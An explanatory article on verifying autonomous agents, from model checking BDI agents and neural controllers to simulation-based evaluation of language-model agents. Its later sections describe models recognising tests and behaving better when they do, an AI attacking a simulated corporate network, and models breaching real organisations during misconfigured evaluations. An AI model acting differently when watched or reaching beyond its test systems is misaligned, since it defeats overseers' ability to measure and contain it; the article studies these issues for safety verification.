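The conclusion probably also holds for the shorter sensor ranges. With instant turns, the separation is roughly proportional to the distance at which the aircraft starts to turn, so the original model would give a separation of about 940 feet for a turn starting at 16,700 feet. Subtracting the original discrepancy of 309 feet leaves about 630 feet. This estimate is rough, and the flight simulator may also differ from a real aircraft.

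### A fuel level that the agent never forgot

Model checking also found a fault that the simulated flights had missed. The Executive asks for its fuel level three times during a mission and should delete each answer after using it. If it keeps an old answer, it can believe in two fuel levels at once and approve a route for which it has too little fuel. The property is

□(B fuel_level → ♢¬B fuel_level)

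where "fuel_level" stands for one particular answer. AJPF found a violation in 5 minutes and 41 seconds. The researchers printed the agent's beliefs at the point of the error and found that one fuel level remained at the end of the mission. The program had three requests but only two deletions, and the missing one belonged to the preparations for taxiing at the start. They added it, and the property then held in a check that took almost two hours.

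The flight simulator had not exposed the fault because the aircraft always had enough fuel. Both fuel levels in the Executive's memory were high enough for any route, so the error had no visible effect.

AJPF's statistics show that it found the error on the first run it explored, after storing 28 states and without going back to try a different branch. Every mission includes the preparations for taxiing, so a single simulated flight would probably have been enough if a checker had looked for old fuel levels in the agent's memory at the end. Finding the fault depended on checking a precise property about the agent's beliefs rather than on searching exhaustively. The exhaustive search was more valuable after the repair, when AJPF explored 365 states to confirm that no fuel level remained on any run.

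The repair may also have caused a new problem. The Executive now deletes the fuel level when it asks for a cruise route, but another of the 23 properties requires it to have a belief about the fuel level when it orders the aircraft to fly that route. None of its three requests for the fuel level comes between those two steps. Webster and colleagues report rechecking only the property about deletion. Rechecking all the properties after each change would rule out this kind of problem, but would take more computing time.

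### Handing an object to a person

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) applied three methods to the same requirements. Their robot, BERT 2, hands an object to a person as part of a manufacturing task. Each method needed its own description of the system and its own version of the requirements.

| Method | System | Form of the requirement |
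|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model checking with PRISM | a model with timing and probabilities, written by hand | a logical formula |
| Simulation | the robot's real code, with a simulated robot and person | an automatic checker |
| Experiments | the real robot with people | ordinary text |

Experiments are more realistic than simulation but cover less, because they take the most time and raise safety and ethical concerns. The requirements involve a similar trade-off. A formula states a requirement most precisely, but only a requirement written in text can include conditions such as whether the person is satisfied.

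Webster and colleagues call their approach corroborative because they use each method to check the others. If two methods disagree about a requirement, someone has to find out whether the error is in one of the descriptions or in the robot itself.

An invented example, based on the three-second deadline for letting go in the tests by Araiza-Illan and colleagues, shows how this works. Suppose that, in the PRISM model, opening the hand takes one second, and the model checker reports that the robot always meets the deadline. In the simulator, the robot sometimes takes four seconds. There are at least three possible explanations:

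- The real hand takes longer to open than the model assumes, so the model needs a longer time and the robot needs a faster hand.
- The automatic checker starts counting when the person touches the object, before the sensors show that the person is ready, so the checker is wrong.
- The simulated hand is slower than the real one, so the simulator is wrong.

An experiment can distinguish between these explanations by measuring how long the real hand takes. The engineers then correct whatever is wrong and repeat the other checks.

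In the handover study, Webster and colleagues report that the methods disagreed over two requirements. They refined the models and requirements until the results from the three methods agreed, and concluded that this gives more confidence than any one method alone. That seems right for finding mistakes, since a disagreement is a good sign that something needs correcting.

The final agreement is weaker evidence, because engineers who keep making corrections until the methods agree will reach agreement even if some of the corrections were wrong. They would learn more from experiments they had not used to make the corrections. The aircraft study has the same weakness, because the researchers took the model's turn rate from the flight simulator and then compared the two again on the same manoeuvre.

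Methods can also agree because one of them never tested the rule. The 100 random simulations by Araiza-Illan and colleagues never produced a person who was ready, so if a model checker had reported a pass for the rule about letting go, the simulations would have agreed with it but added no support.

### How much do the comparisons prove?

Michael Fisher, one of AJPF's developers, is an author of all three main studies, on the satellite, the aircraft and the handover. In 2021 slides, Fisher recommends formally verifying an agent's decisions, simulating or testing the control system, and then testing the whole machine. The studies support this division of labour with concrete examples, but people who develop a method are likely to choose systems that suit it and to use it unusually well.

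Fisher also warns in the slides that every probabilistic model of a real environment is wrong, often by an unknown amount, and that evidence from them is therefore weak. This applies to the PRISM model in the handover study too, and is a good reason to compare such models with experiments.

None of the three studies is a controlled comparison. In the satellite study, model checking came after testing, so it could find only the faults that testing had left. The researchers don't list the faults they corrected during testing. If they had started with AJPF, the simulator might have found the errors that AJPF had left. They also had to read the agent's code closely to list its percepts, and that reading might have revealed some of the missing plans without a model checker.

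Computing times aren't enough to compare the methods either. AJPF took less than six minutes to find the fuel fault, but this doesn't include the time people spent writing the property and the model of the environment, or tracing the error back to a missing deletion. A fair comparison of faults found per hour would have to count this work for every method.

Researchers could plant known faults in copies of the same agent and give separate teams equal time to find them, each with a different method. The result would still depend on the mix of faults, because a model checker is better suited to finding missing plans for rare combinations of percepts, and a simulator to finding wrong distances or slow turns.

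## Can agents built on neural networks or language models be checked in these ways?

The satellite and aircraft agents follow plans that a person can read, but many newer agents have no such plans. In a neural network, numbers pass through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on a function of the total. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network performs well, so no line of the program corresponds to "if there is an obstacle, stop". A language model is a very large neural network that produces text, and it becomes an agent when other software carries out the commands in that text.

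Without plans, a model checker can't list the few options that apply at each step. A network also has no store of beliefs, so formulas such as "B obstacle" have no defined meaning, and properties have to be about inputs, outputs and the outside world. The inputs are harder to cover too. The vehicle agent had four combinations of percepts, but a network that reads a distance in metres has infinitely many possible inputs, and a language model can receive almost any text.

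The three definitions still make sense, but they demand much more.

| Method | Neural controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | one run in a simulator | one attempt at a task in a test environment |
| Single-environment verification | one run, if the network makes no random choices | every text the model could produce at every step |
| All-environment verification | every permitted sequence of numerical inputs | every text it could produce in reply to every text it could receive |

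Even single-environment verification is infeasible for a language model. If the model chooses from 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^50 possible texts of ten fragments. The drone's model checker saved work by merging different sequences that led to the same state, but a language model's next output can depend on all the text so far, so its sequences can rarely be merged.

A language model usually chooses its next fragment of text by a method that gives every fragment a probability above zero. If a command would delete a database, the agent therefore writes that command in at least one possible run. This makes the property "the agent never deletes the database" false, unless other software excludes unlikely fragments or blocks the command. A more useful question is how probable such a run is.

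### Turning a network into inequalities

All-environment verification is possible for small neural controllers, within limits. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for agents without memory in environments that can respond to each action in a limited number of ways.

**1. Encode the network.** Each hidden neuron computes a total z and outputs x = max(0, z). If z is known to lie between −2 and 3, this is equivalent to

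x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ 3d, x ≤ z + 2(1 − d)

where d is either 0 or 1. Setting d = 1 forces x = z, and d = 0 forces x = 0. Similar inequalities for every neuron describe the whole network exactly. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem for which fast solvers exist.

**2. The number of steps must be limited.** The program needs a copy of the network for each step. Akintunde and colleagues prove that without a limit, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it eventually reaches a goal, even if the environment has no choices. The numbers in the state can have unlimited digits, so such a system can imitate any computer, as the robot did with its position on a grid.

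If the environment can respond to each action in three ways, branching on its responses over ten steps gives 3^10 = 59,049 sequences.

**4. Search for a violation.** The solver looks for a starting state and a sequence of responses that together break the property. If no such combination exists, the property holds on every run up to the limit.

The starting state can be a range of numbers, so one check can cover infinitely many starting points, whereas AJPF had to try 1,001 sensor ranges one at a time.

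### A frozen lake and two aircraft

Akintunde and colleagues first tried this on an agent that crosses a frozen lake, a grid of nine squares with two holes. The agent's network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The ice is slippery, so the agent may move in its chosen direction or to either side. When the researchers split the problem by sequence, the solver took 111 seconds to show that the agent avoids the holes for ten steps, but it hit the one-hour time limit when they ran the same check as a single large program.

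A lake this small doesn't really need a solver. The network has no memory, so someone could run it once for each of the nine squares and list every possible move. The ten-step result also holds for any number of steps, because if the agent can reach a square at all, it can do so within eight moves.

The agent was not guaranteed to be at its goal after a given number of steps. The cause is probably the slippery ice rather than the network. If a slip towards the edge leaves the agent where it is, any agent could keep slipping and never leave the starting corner.

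The second test was an aircraft collision-avoidance system made of nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Every second, one of the networks selects an instruction for the pilot, such as "climb", and the pilot may respond with any of three accelerations. Another aircraft starts between 129 and 133 feet below and flies level. The property to check is that the vertical gap stays above 100 feet.

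The property held for ten seconds when the first aircraft was initially descending at 19.5 feet per second, but not at 22.5. In the counterexample, the gap starts at 129 feet, and the pilot obeys the instruction to climb with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, about 8.05 feet per second squared. After three seconds, the aircraft has sunk by

22.5 × 3 − ½ × 8.05 × 3² ≈ 31.3 feet

which leaves a gap of 97.7 feet. A pilot who accelerated at a third of gravity would have kept the gap above 105 feet, so a simulation with that pilot would have missed the violation.

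Neither the pass nor the failure shows whether the aircraft will collide, because the check starts when they are 25 seconds from meeting and ends when they are still 15 seconds away. Covering all 25 seconds would involve about 850 billion sequences of pilot responses. The solver already took between 0.3 seconds and more than an hour on the tenth second, depending on the initial rate of descent.

### Checking longer runs

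Newer tools often save time by calculating ranges instead of exact values. Suppose a vehicle's position x is between 0 and 1, and its controller always moves it by −x. The vehicle will land on 0. But a tool that uses only the range of the movement, −1 to 0, calculates that the new position is between −1 and 1. After another step, the range is −2 to 2. The true position is inside the range, so a proof based on the range would be sound, but the range soon becomes too wide to prove anything.

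Two remedies are to keep track of how the movement depends on x and to split the starting range into smaller pieces and check each one. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, do both with an algorithm called CLIPPER, which can also allow for any disturbance within a declared range at every step. They tested it on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. The requirements hold in eight of these problems, and CLIPPER proved this for six of the eight, over as many as 50 steps. CLIPPER solved every problem that any of the five other tools they ran could solve.

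The two failures involved a docking spacecraft and a quadrotor with twelve state variables. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) similarly reports that even a weaker check, which gives no formal guarantee, failed on a system of that size.

| Source | System | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues | frozen lake, 2 layers of 32 neurons | 10 | 111 s |
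| Hosseini and colleagues | moon lander, 2 layers of 32 neurons with memory | 10 | 396–553 s |
| Hosseini and colleagues | pole on a cart, 2 layers of 16 neurons with memory | no limit | 5–12 s |
| Akinwande and colleagues | cruise control | 50 | 0.5 s |
| Akinwande and colleagues | steered vehicle | 50 | 79 s |

The two rows that don't involve a frozen lake or a vehicle come from *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025), which studies networks that carry information from one step to the next. For the moon lander, an older method took more than two hours to check five steps and did not finish checking six.

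### Proofs without a time limit

The cart in the table has to keep a pole upright forever, starting from the centre with the pole vertical. To prove that one network does this, Hosseini and colleagues found an invariant, a set of states that contains the starting state and that the system can never leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system is safe at every step. No algorithm can always find such a set, so the search sometimes ends without an answer.

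An invented example with a drug shows how this works. Suppose half of the drug in a patient's blood remains when the next dose is due, and no dose adds more than 10 units. If the level after one dose is at most 20, then after the next it is at most

½ × 20 + 10 = 20

The level therefore never exceeds 20, however many doses follow. The proof holds for any neural network that never gives a dose above 10. Checking that limit involves only the network, not the patient.

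*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, describes a method called VerSAILLE that uses this division of labour. Engineers first prove, using theorem-proving software, that any controller that stays within certain limits is safe. They then turn those limits into a requirement for the neural network and check the network alone against it. If the network passes, the safety guarantee applies to it for unlimited time. Researchers have demonstrated the method on aircraft collision avoidance.

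### Language models and repeated simulation

Checks of language-model agents mostly have to rely on simulation. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

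If the attempts were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65%. This range applies only to this network, which had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts. AISI therefore says it can't be sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

Three successes prove that the model can complete this attack. Ten failures would have been much less informative, because the success rate could still have been as high as 26%. A larger budget might also have changed the outcome, since AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and expects the model to do better with more.

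In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The difference from the April result could easily be chance, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, that the earlier version had not managed. The April figures therefore no longer described the agent, even though the product's name was the same.

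### Generating more scenarios

Repeating one attack shows how much the agent's behaviour varies in one environment. To vary the environment too, researchers have started to generate scenarios automatically. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes a description of a behaviour, generates scenarios in which it might occur, and measures how often and how severely it does. The paper reports results for four behaviours in 16 models. The tool's scores correlated strongly with the researchers' own judgments, and it could distinguish ordinary models from ones deliberately set up to misbehave.

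*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes in more detail how such scenarios are produced. Experts wrote seven complete examples for each family of scenarios. A language model then produced 100 candidates for each of 16 types of risk, and filtering left 67 of each, or 1,072 in total. These tests cover a wide range but are still a sample, so the bounds on failure rates from simulation apply only to the mixture of scenarios that the generator produces. A generator that imitates seven examples per family may never produce some situations in which the agent would fail.

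Other researchers start with a realistic task and change what the agent encounters along the way. This resembles placing the agent in an unrestricted environment, except that the researchers choose the changes. *AgentPerturb* (2026) found that agents rarely questioned altered inputs and often passed on corrupted information without checking it. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests whether agents change their approach when conditions change during command-line tasks. According to the paper, its failure rates apply only to these simple, curated tests.

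### Tests that a model can recognise

All these estimates assume that the agent behaves in tests as it would in real use. A language model may notice signs that a situation is artificial, such as an implausible company name or a suspiciously convenient password. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a tool for automated behavioural tests, added measures to make its scenarios more realistic so that models would be less likely to recognise them as tests.

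A model may recognise a test without behaving differently, so researchers have to compare its behaviour in scenarios that are identical except for the signs that reveal a test. If its behaviour does change, the effect on the results can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases and in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, it will misbehave in only 2% of all tests. Running more of the same tests won't correct this error, because it only makes the estimate of 2% more precise.

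Checking every input would avoid this weakness, though nobody can do this for a language model. A model can recognise a test only from the input it receives, and the full set of inputs includes both those that look like tests and those that look real.

### Proving something about a filter

The 2025 and 2026 proofs by Hosseini and by Akinwande and their colleagues cover the network itself, together with a simplified environment. VerSAILLE also checks the network itself, against limits from a separate proof. These methods can't simply be scaled up to a language model, which may have billions of weights.

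Engineers could instead check an abstraction of the agent, such as a small diagram of its typical steps drawn from its records. The result would apply to the agent itself only if the diagram included everything the agent might do, and engineers can't establish that from past records.

A more practical option is to verify a small component that every action has to pass through. The 2025 robot in the nuclear store uses this design, with a verified one-plan agent, and the design can also work with a language model.

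Suppose a language-model agent pays a company's invoices. A filter adds up the day's payments and blocks any payment that would take the total above £1,000. The total starts at zero. A permitted payment leaves it at or below £1,000, and a blocked one doesn't change it, so it never exceeds £1,000. This is another invariant, and the proof holds whatever the language model writes. The model is therefore part of an unrestricted environment for the filter, and engineers can apply the 2013 method to the filter.

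The proof doesn't cover whether the agent pays the right invoices. If someone alters the account number on an invoice, the agent may pay a thief £900 without breaking the rule. A filter that blocks every payment would also satisfy the rule. The guarantee fails if the agent has another way to pay, such as logging in to the bank's website. Many requirements are also harder to state than a spending limit. A filter can compare two numbers, but it might need its own language model to decide whether an email reveals a trade secret.

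### Guarantees that depend on a world model

Engineers need almost no description of the outside world to check the spending limit. But to check a limit on the drug in a patient's blood, they need a world model, which describes how the world responds to the agent's actions, because the same dose can be safe for one person and dangerous for another.

The main argument for such guarantees is that people care about consequences, and inspecting the agent alone cannot establish what those will be. A world model also makes the assumptions explicit, so others can criticise them. A doctor who knows nothing about neural networks can dispute the claim that half of the drug remains between doses. If the claim is right, the proof covers rare sequences of events that simulations would be unlikely to produce.

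However, the guarantee can fail when the model is only slightly wrong. If 60% of the drug remains instead of half, the level can rise to almost 25, even though the network stays within its limit and the proof has no mistakes. The published proofs for neural controllers involve simplifications of this kind. Akinwande and colleagues calculate motion in separate time steps, so their proofs don't cover what happens between steps. Hosseini and colleagues replace curved functions with straight pieces. Fisher's warning about probabilistic models of real environments also applies here.

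How serious this is depends on the subject. Doctors can measure how quickly a patient eliminates a drug, and engineers can add a margin for error. The same approach doesn't work for a language-model agent that exchanges messages with strangers, because nobody has a model of strangers' possible behavior that is both complete and precise enough to prove much.

Even the assumption that an agent under test can affect only test systems may be false. Anadolu Agency reported that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. A filter that blocks every connection to an unapproved address would not rely on this assumption, but engineers would have to make sure that every connection goes through the filter and that the approved addresses belong to test systems.
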